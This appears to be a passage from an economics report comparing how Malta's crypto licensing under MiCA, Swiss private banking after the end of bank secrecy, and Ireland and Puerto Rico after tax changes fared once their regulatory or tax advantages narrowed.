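Far fewer companies hold a MiCA licence than had registered under national laws. Coincub (2026) counted 183 in April 2026, compared with about 3,167 earlier registrations, although one company could have registered in several countries. The number of licensed companies then rose quickly as the July deadline approached. The May figures in the table come from a list reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, and the August figures come from Chmiel (2026), *Germany Leads MiCA Register With 22% of CASP Entities*. Both sources used ESMA's register, but Chmiel merged duplicate entries. A cross-border link is one company's declaration that it intends to serve one other country.

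| Home country | Companies, 22 May 2026 | Companies, 18 August 2026 | Share of cross-border links | Links per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55 | 71 | 7.2% | 5 |
| France | 17 | 34 | 12.1% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 25 | 28 | 11.5% | 19 |
| Cyprus | 12 | 24 | 10.7% | 20 |
| Malta | 13 | 22 | 10.1% | 21 |
| Estonia | 1 | – | – | – |
| All countries | 204 | 323 | 100% | 14 |

Malta has about 0.13% of the EU's people but nearly 7% of its crypto licences. Companies licensed in Malta mostly use the licence to reach the rest of Europe, while many of those licensed in Germany are banks and other firms that serve Germans. The large international exchanges Crypto.com, OKX and Gemini chose Malta, although Gemini had earlier made Ireland its European base. Malta therefore got a better second chance than its first, when even the companies it licensed could do little with the licence.

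The 2018 laws may not be the reason Malta has so many licensed crypto companies. Cyprus is another small EU island with low taxes, English-speaking professionals and a large online trading industry. It passed no comparable law in 2018, yet it now has two more licensed companies than Malta. Malta still has more per person, but the comparison suggests that an early crypto law was unnecessary. Binance, the firm most closely associated with Malta as the "Blockchain Island", applied for its EU licence in Greece.

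Malta's early start may have helped it issue licences sooner under MiCA, which allowed a simplified procedure for companies that already held a full national licence. Malta had a group of these companies and staff who understood their business. It issued its first MiCA licences on 27 January 2025, according to CoinGeek. The Netherlands had issued the EU's first four weeks earlier, on the day the rules took effect. By mid-2025 Malta had issued five, behind only Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11. France and Cyprus had overtaken it by August 2026.

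### The European review

That speed worried other regulators. In April 2025 ESMA began reviewing how the MFSA had licensed one unnamed company, and it published a summary on 10 July. The reviewers found that the MFSA's staff and resources fully met expectations, its supervision largely met them, and its licensing only partially met them. When the MFSA granted the licence, it had not resolved important questions about the company's business plan, conflicts of interest, management, computer systems and controls on money laundering. The reviewers could not see why it had not made the company fix the main problems first, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation allowing cryptocurrency firms*.

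According to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, the summary also recommended that all national regulators examine how fast an applicant expects to grow, how much it depends on sister companies and whether it could respond to a hack. A licence from any one regulator affects customers across the EU.

The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review the same day. It said it was "largely meeting expectations" overall and presented the result as proof of its seven years' experience with crypto firms. Buttigieg later accepted that licensing was the weak point and promised to carry out all the recommendations by the end of September. He said Malta would then be better at both supervising and attracting companies. A regulator that counts attracting companies as a success has a reason to approve them quickly, even when its staff know the industry well.

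The review offers some evidence that early rules build expertise. The MFSA's total staff grew from 230 in 2018 to 550 in 2025, and it recruited crypto specialists and trained its own supervisors. But this expertise came from examining applicants and rejecting or discouraging most of them. Estonia started a year earlier and issued roughly a hundred times as many licences, yet its approach left it with only one MiCA company in May 2026. An early law that mainly attracts registrations therefore seems to give a regulator little it can use later.

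Malta's regulator can also have expertise without crypto companies employing many people there. MiCA requires a company to have its registered office in the country that licenses it and to carry out at least some of its services there, but its managers can work anywhere in the EU. Neither the 22 licences nor the 10.1% of cross-border links measures how many people these companies employ in Malta. The companies' choice of Malta suggests that its licence is attractive, but it is weaker evidence that a cluster like the one in gambling has formed.

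When the rules are the same everywhere, jurisdictions can still differ in how quickly and strictly their regulators apply them. In September 2025 France, Italy and Austria asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly. Malta objected, according to Reuters' *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision* (2025). That December the European Commission proposed putting every crypto service provider under ESMA (Council of the EU, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *'Blockchain Island' Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026) noted that Malta would lose direct oversight of Crypto.com and Gemini.

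Most member states preferred to transfer only the significant companies, and many wanted to define significance mainly by the number of active users (Council of the EU's *Cyprus Presidency's Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package (MISP)* (2026)). Finance ministers agreed a common position on the wider package on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026)). Austria's finance ministry said the country backed the compromise despite not getting everything it wanted (APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026)). Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbying consultancy's newsletter, estimates that ten to fifteen crypto companies are affected. National regulators sitting together on ESMA's board could still pause most of its decisions.

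The European Parliament has yet to agree to the transfer. If it goes ahead, a large exchange in Malta will have the same supervisor as one in Paris or Berlin, while smaller companies will remain with the MFSA. Large exchanges will then have less reason to be in Malta unless its taxes, staff or experience with the industry are worth the cost of an office there.

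## Switzerland: private banking after the end of bank secrecy

Swiss private banking, the management of rich people's money, is older and much larger than Zug's crypto cluster. From the 1920s, it attracted foreign clients partly because Swiss banks did not report them to their home tax authorities. Foreign governments ended that advantage between 2009 and 2018. Foreigners now keep more money in Swiss banks than they did in 2000, but Switzerland's share of the world market has more than halved since the 2008 financial crisis.

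### What secrecy was worth

A Swiss law of 1934 made it a crime for bank staff to reveal a client's affairs. Simply failing to declare income was not a crime under Swiss law, so Switzerland would not help a foreign government investigate it. French banks automatically reported a French saver's investment income to the tax authorities, but Swiss banks did not, so the authorities had to rely on the saver to declare it (Johannesen and Zucman, *The End of Bank Secrecy*, 2014). At a tax rate of 40%, a saver who hid the income from a €10m portfolio earning 4% a year avoided €160,000 in tax each year.

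Most clients seem to have used this opportunity. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, cite estimates that owners failed to report 90% to 95% of offshore financial wealth in 2007–08. They add that some clients had main motives other than tax, such as buying investments unavailable at home or hiding money from a spouse, a business partner or a regulator.

The client had the rule advantage and could transfer an account far more easily than a company can move its staff. The moving cost M was therefore low, although leaving did not cancel old tax debts and could attract attention.

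### How foreigners lost it

The European Union acted first. From 2005, Swiss banks had to withhold tax on the interest they paid to EU residents, but did not have to name them. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*, the tax reduced EU-owned deposits in Switzerland by 30% to 40%. Clients with undeclared money moved it to other offshore centres or put their accounts in the name of holding companies.

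American prosecutors did more damage. In 2008 UBS, the largest Swiss bank, admitted that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. It paid $780m in February 2009 to avoid a trial, and the Swiss government later agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. Wegelin, a private bank founded in 1741, pleaded guilty in 2013 and closed. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty the next year and paid $2.6bn, and about 80 other banks paid a total of $1.36bn to avoid prosecution. The United States had cut Antigua's bookmakers off from American card payments, and it had similar power over Swiss banks because they needed to deal in dollars.

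The US Congress made reporting routine with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. It requires foreign banks to report their American clients' accounts to the US tax authority, and those that refuse lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Other governments then wanted the same information about their own residents, and in 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard. Under the standard, banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and investment income to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the clients' home countries every year (Parrinello, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, 2026). Swiss banks began collecting this information in January 2017, and Switzerland first sent it abroad in 2018. Bank secrecy still applies within Switzerland to the accounts of Swiss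 residents.

### Where the money went

Before the common standard, governments had tried to get bank information through separate treaties. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 such agreements. Within five days, all of them had promised to do so. But under these treaties, a government could ask only about a particular taxpayer it already had reason to suspect. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010.

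Johannesen and Zucman tested whether the treaties brought money home. They used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, covering late 2003 to mid-2011, on the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 havens. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. After a treaty, deposits in the haven by the other country's residents typically fell by about 11% relative to pairs without one. If tax evaders owned about half of all haven deposits, as the available evidence suggested, their deposits fell by about 22%. Deposits that banks hold with each other, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not respond to treaties, so a general decline in the havens' business is unlikely to explain the result.

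Most of the money that moved went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed with a haven raised its residents' deposits in havens without one by about 1.2%. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits between 2007 and 2011, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. In secret recordings from France, a wealth manager whose client had $160m in two undeclared Swiss accounts suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such treaty with France.

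The treaties did not make clients who stayed in Switzerland noticeably more honest. French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned there in 2011, and declarations rose no faster in EU countries that had signed a treaty than in those that had not. *Tax Evasion in New Disguise* (Menkhoff and Miethe, 2017) found a larger initial fall in haven deposits, 27.5%, but the effect faded over time, and treaties signed after 2010 had no further effect.

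The Common Reporting Standard left depositors far fewer places to hide money from tax authorities. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that it reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. In the working paper version (2018, updated in 2020), they followed deposits owned by residents of 41 EU and OECD countries from late 2014 to autumn 2017, and compared six havens, including Switzerland and Hong Kong, with non-havens. Deposits in the havens fell by about $46bn after the havens passed their reporting laws. Once the standard took effect, deposits in the United States, which has not joined it, rose by 10.9%, or about $60bn, relative to other non-havens.

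These totals do not trace individual accounts. The American gain was larger than the havens' loss, so at least some of the money must have come from elsewhere. The study also ended a year before Switzerland sent its first data abroad, and it covered only deposits, while about three-quarters of foreigners' funds in Switzerland were in shares and bonds. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) used data up to 2018 and found that automatic exchange reduced foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres by 25% on average.

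### Why staying outside can pay

A haven can gain when most others join an agreement. Suppose ten havens each hold $10bn of undeclared money. If one starts reporting its clients and half of its money moves to the other nine, each of them gains about $0.6bn. If nine start reporting and half of their money moves to the tenth, its holdings grow to $55bn. It can also raise its fees, because clients who want secrecy have no other haven to use. The reward for staying out grows as more havens join, which is why Johannesen and Zucman favoured one agreement covering all havens over a series of separate treaties.

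Small havens can seldom get this reward, because large countries can threaten them, as the G20 did in 2009. The United States can hold out more easily. It receives information about Americans under FATCA but sends much less in return, and nothing about the real owners of shell companies, according to Casi and colleagues. In *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion*, the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2025) calls the United States the favourite destination for hidden wealth.

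Faye and colleagues estimate that the share of the world's offshore wealth held in the United States, which is outside the common standard for exchanging data, rose from 2% in 2001 to 10% in 2023. Hong Kong and the United Kingdom exchange data under the standard, and their shares each reached 20%. So being outside the standard is an advantage, but it does not explain most of the shift away from Switzerland.

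A country can also adopt the standard but enforce it weakly. Parrinello cites research by Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues, who found that strong enforcement in havens increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect. Some owners instead bought assets the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or $45bn, went into British property.

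### How much remains hidden

The best recent estimate of offshore wealth relies on a gap in international statistics. When a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them, but no country records the matching asset. Faye and colleagues add up these missing assets, estimate bank deposits separately, and arrive at a total of about $13 trillion for 2023. That is about 10% of the world's yearly output, roughly the same share as in 2001.

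Much less of this money is now hidden. Danish tax records suggest that 17% of Danes' foreign financial wealth is still hidden from the authorities. Denmark is probably a favourable case, since Parrinello reports that havens disclose about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. If 17% of the whole $13 trillion were hidden, the total would be about $2.2 trillion, and at 40% it would be about $5.2 trillion. The higher figure is especially uncertain, because owners may declare money that banks fail to report.

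The Tax Justice Network's figure is far higher, at $13.6 trillion, because it treats the whole gap between recorded assets and liabilities as hidden wealth. That was a reasonable approximation when owners declared almost nothing, but it no longer is. The offshore total has barely changed relative to world output even though hiding money has become much harder, so Faye and colleagues conclude that tax evasion cannot be the main reason people keep money offshore today.

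### Swiss banking before and after

Most of the later figures in the table come from the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Swiss financial sector Key figures 2026* (2026). The number of banks in 2007 is from the BIS's *Red Book statistical update* (2009), the securities figure for 2000 is from Swissinfo, and the last row is from the Swiss Bankers Association's *Banking Barometer 2026* (2026). Jobs are full-time equivalents.

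| | Before or during the change | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 330 (2007), 275 (2014) | 230 (2024) |
| Foreign-owned banks | 118 (2014) | 85 (2024) |
| Bank jobs | 114,481 (2015) | 106,797 (2025) |
| Jobs in related financial services | 55,316 (2015) | 71,412 (2025) |
| Value added by banks | CHF 36.3bn (2014) | CHF 42.1bn (2024) |
| Securities held for foreign clients | CHF 2,056bn (2000), CHF 2,896bn (2015) | CHF 4,008bn (2025) |
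| Foreign clients' share of assets managed | 49.3% (2015) | 45.9% (2025) |

The number of banks fell by about three a year from 2003 to 2007 and by about eight a year from 2007 to 2014, when the pressure on secrecy was strongest. Of the 45 banks that disappeared in the next ten years, 33 were foreign-owned. Some of these had probably come to Switzerland mainly to offer secrecy, though the rising cost of complying with regulations also encourages small banks to merge or close.

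Jobs held up better than the number of banks. Banks employed 7% fewer people in 2025 than in 2015, while employment in related services, which include independent asset managers, grew by 29%. The latest losses have little to do with secrecy. The Swiss Bankers Association, which uses a narrower count, attributes the entire fall of 2,345 jobs in 2025 to the big banks. UBS has been absorbing Credit Suisse since taking it over in 2023.

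Rising share prices make the growth in foreign clients' assets look stronger than it was. The value of their securities rose 38% in ten years, or about 3.3% a year, which rising markets could have produced without any new money. The franc's rise had the opposite effect, reducing the franc value of clients' dollar and euro investments. Institutions such as funds also own about four-fifths of these securities, so the total is a poor measure of private banking. Foreign private clients held CHF 709bn in 2025, up 44% since 2015, but that figure excludes money that some rich families hold through companies or funds.

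Switzerland managed almost half of the world's offshore household wealth before the 2008 crisis and 22% in 2023. The world total was about $6 trillion in 2008, so Switzerland managed a little under $3 trillion then. In 2023 it managed about $2.9 trillion. The two estimates use slightly different methods, and stock prices were low in 2008. Still, the estimates suggest that Switzerland's share fell mostly because growth in offshore wealth went to other centres.

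Hong Kong has narrowly overtaken Switzerland in Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) yearly ranking of cross-border wealth hubs. *Hong Kong overtakes Switzerland as world's top cross-border wealth hub* (The Star, 2026) puts the 2025 totals at $2.95 trillion for Hong Kong and $2.94 trillion for Switzerland, a difference too small to mean much by itself. *Hong Kong Set To Overtake Switzerland As Top Cross-Border Wealth Hub* (Burroughes, 2026) puts Singapore at $2.1 trillion. BCG expects the gap between Hong Kong and Switzerland to widen by 2030, when it forecasts totals of $4.6 trillion in Hong Kong, $4.0 trillion in Switzerland and $3.3 trillion in Singapore.

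Secrecy explains little of the two Asian centres' recent growth, because both, like Switzerland, began collecting data under the common standard in 2017. BCG (2026) attributes Hong Kong's rise mainly to money from mainland China, new share listings and higher share prices.

### Did skill keep the clients?

Some clients who had come to Switzerland to hide money declared it and kept the same banker. Swiss banks' clients come mainly from western Europe, according to Wealth Professional's *Hong Kong dethrones Switzerland as the world's top wealth hub*, and their governments now receive their account data. Most of them must therefore value something other than hiding money from the tax office.

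Bankers tend to credit their own skill. Growth in related financial jobs fits that explanation, but income fits it less well. Switzerland's receipts from exporting financial services rose from CHF 20.4bn in 2015 to CHF 24.4bn in 2025, about half as fast as foreign clients' securities, so receipts fell from about 0.70% of those securities to 0.61%. This measure is rough, because exports include other services and competition has lowered fees in many countries. Still, one would expect such a fall if clients had once paid extra for secrecy and no longer did.

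Switzerland also offers a stable currency, reliable courts and a long tradition of neutrality, although it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. finews.asia's *Global Wealth Report* links recent demand to wealthy clients seeking political stability. The franc is probably a minor reason to hold a Swiss account. The Swiss Bankers Association's figures imply that only a little over a third of foreign clients' securities are in francs, and a bank in London or Singapore can also buy franc investments. Courts and political stability are harder to replace because they protect the account whatever currency it holds.

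Hong Kong and Singapore have grown without Swiss neutrality or the franc, so neither is essential. But both centers have experienced bankers and are close to Asia's new fortunes, so their success doesn't show how much skill mattered and how much location did. Switzerland's record doesn't isolate the effect of skill either, because the country kept both its experienced bankers and its stability throughout the period.

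Cyprus shows the risk for havens that lack such stability. It was among the havens that gained the most when others signed treaties, but in 2013 its banking system nearly collapsed, and large depositors at its two biggest banks lost much of their money.

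## Ireland and Puerto Rico: investment when a tax advantage shrinks

Low corporate tax can attract factories and offices as well as money, and a drug plant is much harder to move than a deposit in a Swiss bank. From the mid-twentieth century, Ireland and Puerto Rico both used low taxes to attract American manufacturers. Ireland's tax advantage has shrunk considerably since 2003, yet foreign companies there have kept hiring. Puerto Rico lost most of its advantage between 1996 and 2006, and by the mid-2010s it had lost about half of its manufacturing jobs.

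### Ireland's offer since 1956

In 1956 Ireland halved its tax on profits from new exports, and two years later it removed the tax. After Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, the European Commission objected to a tax break for exports alone. Ireland replaced it in 1981 with a 10% rate on all manufacturing profits, but let existing companies keep the export relief until 1990. The Commission later also objected to the 10% rate, because it favoured some industries over others. In 2003 Ireland set a 12.5% rate on all companies' trading profits. Manufacturers that already had the 10% rate kept it until the end of 2010.

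Each of these changes tightened the terms for manufacturers only slightly, and with long notice. For service companies, the 12.5% rate was a large cut, since Ireland's standard rate was still 32% in 1998. Google opened its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003, and other internet companies followed.

Since then, Ireland's advantage has narrowed mainly because other countries have cut their taxes. Britain lowered its rate from 30% in 2007 to 19% in 2017, though it has since raised it to 25%. The United States cut its federal rate from 35% to 21% in 2018. On €100m of profit, a company would have paid €22.5m less at Ireland's rate than at the American rate in 2017, and €8.5m less in 2018. At the 15% that large groups now owe in Ireland, the difference is €6m. This comparison leaves out state taxes, deductions and American tax on foreign profits, but it suggests that Ireland's rule advantage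 over the United States has fallen by almost three-quarters.

Some American groups used to pay far less than 12.5%. Under the "Double Irish" arrangement, they routed royalties through a company registered in Ireland but tax-resident in a place such as Bermuda. Ireland closed this route to new users in 2015 and to everyone else at the end of 2020. Meanwhile, new OECD standards made it harder to book profits where a group had no staff. Many groups responded by moving their patents and software rights to Ireland, where they already employed people. Tighter international rules thus shifted profits to Ireland from havens with little real activity.

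### The 15% minimum

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a global minimum tax. Under it, corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750m must pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in one country, that country has the first right to collect the difference as a top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and after that the other countries where the group operates. A host that keeps a lower rate therefore gives up revenue to another government without becoming more attractive to the company. This gives the minimum tax much the same effect as a customer-country rule.

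Ireland chose to collect the top-up tax itself, starting with profits made in 2024, and companies first paid it in June 2026. *Corporation Tax* (2026), the Irish tax authority's yearly analysis, puts the average effective rate in 2024 at 9.9% of taxable income before the top-up. A large group with €100m of profit taxed at that rate would owe roughly another €5m, less an allowance for its wages and equipment.

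In January 2026 the participating governments, by then 147, weakened the agreement for American companies. Groups with an American parent are now exempt from top-up taxes collected by their home country or by third countries, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026, and the accounting firm RSM says only the United States qualified for it at first. The law firm Skadden (2026) says the change implements a June 2025 deal among the G7 group of rich countries, and that governments will review it by 2029.

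American groups must still pay top-up taxes that the host country collects, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, so they continue to owe 15% in Ireland. But if another country now taxes an American group at 5% and collects no top-up, no third country can claim the difference, and the group keeps it unless American law taxes it. A low-tax country outside the EU could use this to undercut Ireland. Ireland could also drop its own top-up tax, since EU law lets member states decide whether to have one, but it would lose billions of euros a year.

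Ireland also gives some of the money back through a credit for research spending, which it raised to 35% of that spending in 2026. Revenue reports that the number of companies claiming the credit rose from 1,804 in 2023 to 2,165 in 2024, and its cost rose from €976m to €1.26bn. Under the minimum tax, a credit that a government pays out in cash within four years counts as income, not as a tax cut. For example, a group might earn €100m, pay €15m in tax and receive a €5m credit. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the group's rate would be 10% and it would owe €5m more, which would cancel the benefit. Because the credit counts as income, the group has paid €15m on €105m and owes only another €0.75m.

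The first top-up tax payments have been large. The finance department expected an extra €3.2bn in 2026, and The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports a forecast of €5bn for 2027 and €3bn a year in the longer term. Corporate tax receipts rose from €10.0bn in November 2025 to a record €10.8bn in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026), although strong technology earnings also contributed. These receipts are only weak evidence that companies will stay, because moving a factory takes years.

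### Ten companies and more than half the tax

IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign investors, counted about 187,000 jobs at its client companies in 2015 and just over 300,000 in 2024. Employment at these companies rose by about 60% while Ireland's tax advantage over the United States shrank by more than half. Figures from Revenue, the Irish tax authority, put foreign-owned multinationals at 37% of about 2.8 million employments in 2024, or over a million. But that count includes second jobs, part-time work and company pensions. It also includes foreign-owned shops and other businesses that serve Irish customers and would probably be in Ireland at any tax rate.

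Corporate tax comes from a much smaller group. Ireland collected €32.9bn in 2025, excluding back taxes that the EU's Court of Justice had ordered Apple to pay. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of the €32.9bn. The table, calculated from Revenue's figures, compares tax with employment. The number of employments at other companies is for 2024.

| Companies, by tax paid in 2025 | Corporate tax | Employments | Tax per employment |
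|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | €18.6bn | 28,331 | €657,000 |
| Next 90 | €6.7bn | 71,903 | €93,000 |
| All others | €7.7bn | about 2.7 million | about €2,800 |

The ten largest taxpayers provided 56% of the revenue and about 1% of the employments. Some belong to groups that employ their staff through a sister company, but even the ten largest groups paid about €453,000 in tax per employment. The jobs are valuable, with pay at the top ten companies averaging just under €130,000, but the tax is several times the payroll, and much of it depends on where the groups hold their patents and software.

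This concentration has grown. The ten largest groups paid about a third of corporate tax in 2008 and 59% in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Changes could leave Ireland 'even more reliant' on corporation tax*. Three companies, which The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) identifies as Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, paid 46% of the 2024 total, or about €13bn. Receipts from so few companies can drop quickly. The ten that paid the most in 2022 paid €13.0bn that year and €11.0bn in 2023.

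*Supporting items* (2026), from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the independent budget monitor, classes corporate tax as "excess" if growth in domestic business cannot explain it. The Council estimates that about 61% of revenue from the new top-up tax is excess. Without excess receipts, the government's 2025 surplus of 1.8% of GDP becomes a deficit of 2.1% of national income, on a measure that removes most of the multinationals' profits. The Council's debt ratios imply that national income on this measure was only about 53% of GDP. Irish GDP is therefore a poor guide to real activity, but the jobs show that there is a good deal of it.

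### What Section 936 gave Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico is a US territory with no voting member of Congress. From the late 1940s, its government exempted new factories from local taxes. In 1976, Congress replaced an older provision of the US tax code with Section 936, which gave American corporations a credit that cancelled federal tax on what they earned in Puerto Rico and other US possessions. They could also bring the profits home without paying further federal tax.

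The credit depended on profit, so it was worth most to companies with valuable patents. A drug company could develop a medicine in New Jersey, transfer the patent to a Puerto Rican subsidiary, and make the pills and report most of the profit there. Feliciano and Chen (2021), in *Intangible Assets, Corporate Taxes and the Relocation of Pharmaceutical Establishments*, found that drug companies received about half of the credits but provided only 20% of the programme's jobs. The credit per job was therefore about four times as large in the drug industry as in other industries. The US government's audit office estimated that in 1987 the tax benefit was about $70,000 per drug employee, compared with average pay of around $26,500.

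Figures like these made the credit politically vulnerable. Congress capped it in 1993 and repealed it in 1996 through the Small Business Job Protection Act. The repeal applied to new investors immediately, but companies already in Puerto Rico could claim a reduced credit until 2006.

Many companies responded to the repeal by reorganising their Puerto Rican operations as foreign subsidiaries. This let them postpone federal tax until they brought the profits home, so the repeal did not expose all of their profits to the full American rate of 35%. The audit office found in 2006 that these subsidiaries had replaced much of the activity of the old Section 936 companies, and that value added in manufacturing had stayed fairly steady between 1997 and 2002.

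### Counting the losses

Jobs fell much further than value added. Puerto Rico had roughly 160,000 manufacturing jobs in the mid-1990s, 110,000 in 2006 and 75,000 in 2016. But factories on the mainland also cut 28% of their jobs between 1995 and 2016, even though they didn't lose a special tax credit. Cheaper imports and automation would probably have eliminated many of Puerto Rico's manufacturing jobs even if Congress had kept Section 936.

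In a 2017 working paper, Zadia Feliciano and Andrew Green tried to isolate the effect of the repeal by comparing manufacturing in Puerto Rico and on the mainland before and after it. They estimated that the repeal reduced the number of manufacturers in Puerto Rico by 18.7% to 28.0% and average manufacturing wages by 16.7%. Puerto Rico Report's *Questionable Conclusions on Section 936* disputes their conclusions, partly because government analysts had found that the credit cost Washington more than it benefited Puerto Rico. That is a good argument for repeal, but it does not contradict the estimates, because a subsidy can keep factories open even when it costs the government more than it is worth.

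Feliciano and Meng-Ting Chen later studied drug and medical-device plants, whose number fell by 34% between 1995 and 2017. They attribute about half of that fall to the repeal. Employment in these plants also fell by 34%, no faster than in other industries, although the drug companies had lost the most credit per job. One likely reason is that a drug plant is expensive to replace, since regulators must approve the new one before the company can sell what it makes. In the staying condition, a high moving cost M can keep a factory in place even after R falls sharply.

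Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato found a much larger loss on the mainland in a 2018 paper. Before the repeal, a company that invested in Ohio could shift some of the resulting profit to Puerto Rico and avoid federal tax on it, so the repeal made investing in Ohio more expensive too. Multinationals that had used Section 936 cut their domestic investment by 38% relative to those that had not. They also cut domestic employment by about a million jobs, close to the total number of people then working in Puerto Rico. In an account for the Cato Institute, Suárez Serrato concludes that limits on profit shifting encourage multinationals to move jobs and investment abroad.

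The whole country probably lost fewer than a million jobs. The method measures how far Section 936 companies fell behind other companies, some of which may have taken their customers and hired their workers. Suárez Serrato also found that employment and incomes grew more slowly for over 15 years in the parts of the country where Section 936 companies employed more people. That makes it less likely that local rivals absorbed the workers, but rivals in other regions could have gained jobs.

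Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?*, found that the repeal also reduced the market value of American multinationals with affiliates in Puerto Rico. Investors evidently did not expect these companies to find an equally good substitute for the credit. The companies did not expand their network of tax havens in response, but they could have made more use of the havens they already had. A drug company with a plant in Cork, for example, could move profits to Ireland without opening a subsidiary anywhere new. NBER's *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit*, in which Suárez Serrato summarises both papers, notes that there is little research on what happens to the real economy when such limits work.

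These studies give a wide range of possible losses and disagree most about where the losses fell. For Puerto Rico itself, the estimates imply that the repeal closed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of its factories. But large drug plants remained, and in 2011 the local government began to tax foreign companies' purchases from their Puerto Rican affiliates. Within a few years that tax supplied about a fifth of the government's main budget.

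### Why the outcomes differed

Ireland lost less of its advantage than Puerto Rico did, and over a longer period. Its tax on a large manufacturer's profits rose from nothing to 15% over more than forty years, never by more than ten percentage points at once. Within ten years, a company in Puerto Rico went from owing almost no federal tax to owing up to 35%, either immediately or later. Puerto Rico had time in that decade to look for other industries, but companies also had time to run down old plants and build replacements elsewhere.

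The Irish government could also respond to each objection to its tax policy with a new incentive, because it made its own tax law. It replaced the export relief with a 10% rate, then with a 12.5% rate, and increased the research credit when the 15% minimum tax came in. Puerto Rico had no vote on the repeal of Section 936 and could reduce only its own taxes, which were already low for these companies.

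Ireland and Puerto Rico both had access to a large market, although this access is often given as the reason for Ireland's success. Puerto Rico has traded with the mainland without tariffs since the beginning of the twentieth century. The EU's single market, completed in 1993, made Ireland a better base for selling to the rest of Europe. Puerto Rico, meanwhile, faced more competitors with similar access to the United States, as Mexico gained nearly tariff-free access in 1994 and China joined the WTO in 2001. Puerto Rico therefore lost part of its trade advantage in the same years as its tax advantage.

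Education probably helped Ireland, though it is hard to say how much. The government made secondary school free in 1967, and the pupils who benefited were of working age when American electronics and software companies arrived. Puerto Rico also sent many of its young people to university, but its graduates could move to the mainland without a visa, and its population fell by about 14% between 2000 and 2020. Irish graduates had also emigrated in large numbers until the 1990s, when there were enough jobs at home to bring some of them back. A skilled workforce therefore helps a country keep an industry, but it is also partly a result of keeping one.

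Ireland's foreign companies also work in a wider range of industries. Manufacturers paid €10.7bn of its 2025 corporate tax, information and communication companies €7.0bn and financial companies €4.8bn, according to Revenue. That year, tax from computer makers fell by €1.7bn while tax from chemical and drug companies rose by €3.2bn. Puerto Rico relied more heavily on drug manufacturing, although its drug plants lasted fairly well. Variety may help less by protecting existing jobs than by ensuring that other industries are still hiring.

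All five differences favored Ireland, so comparing these two places cannot show how much each one mattered. The size of the tax increase and control over tax law seem the most important, because Puerto Rico had at least some of the other advantages.

Puerto Rico is also only a proxy for convergence. It lost its advantage because another government withdrew a privilege it had granted, not because Puerto Rico tightened its own rules or a rival copied them. The difference hardly matters to a company deciding whether to keep a plant open, since R falls either way. It matters more to the host government, because a country that loses its advantage through convergence can usually still change its own law, as Ireland did.

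### Do low taxes make countries rich?

*Do Tax Havens Flourish?* (2005), a study of many countries by the economist James Hines, found that real GDP per person in tax havens grew by 3.3% a year between 1982 and 1999, against a world average of 1.4%. Over those 17 years, GDP per person rose by about 74% in the havens and 27% in the world. The major havens had less than 1% of the world's population outside the United States, but 5.7% of the foreign employment of American companies and 8.4% of their foreign property and equipment. So they attracted real activity as well as booked profits, though a larger share of property and equipment than of jobs.

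The growth figures are harder to interpret. Profits that a multinational books in a haven can add to the haven's GDP even if residents never receive them, as in Ireland. Havens also differ from other countries in ways besides taxes. In *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (2009), Dhammika Dharmapala and Hines found that roughly 15% of countries are havens, and that these tend to be small, rich and well governed, with effective courts and little corruption. They estimated that for a typical country of under a million people, improving government from Brazil's level to Portugal's raises the chance of being a haven from about a quarter to about three-fifths.

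Tax havens tend to be well governed, and good government encourages investment at any tax rate, so a simple comparison of havens with other countries overstates the effect of low tax. Controlling for the quality of government only partly corrects this, because the effect of low tax seems to depend on it. Dharmapala and Hines found that a low tax rate attracts much more American investment to a well-governed country than to a badly governed one. Governments that could expect little from a tax cut therefore have less reason to try one, and the countries that become havens are mostly those where a cut was likely to work. Their record probably overstates what another country would gain by copying their rates.

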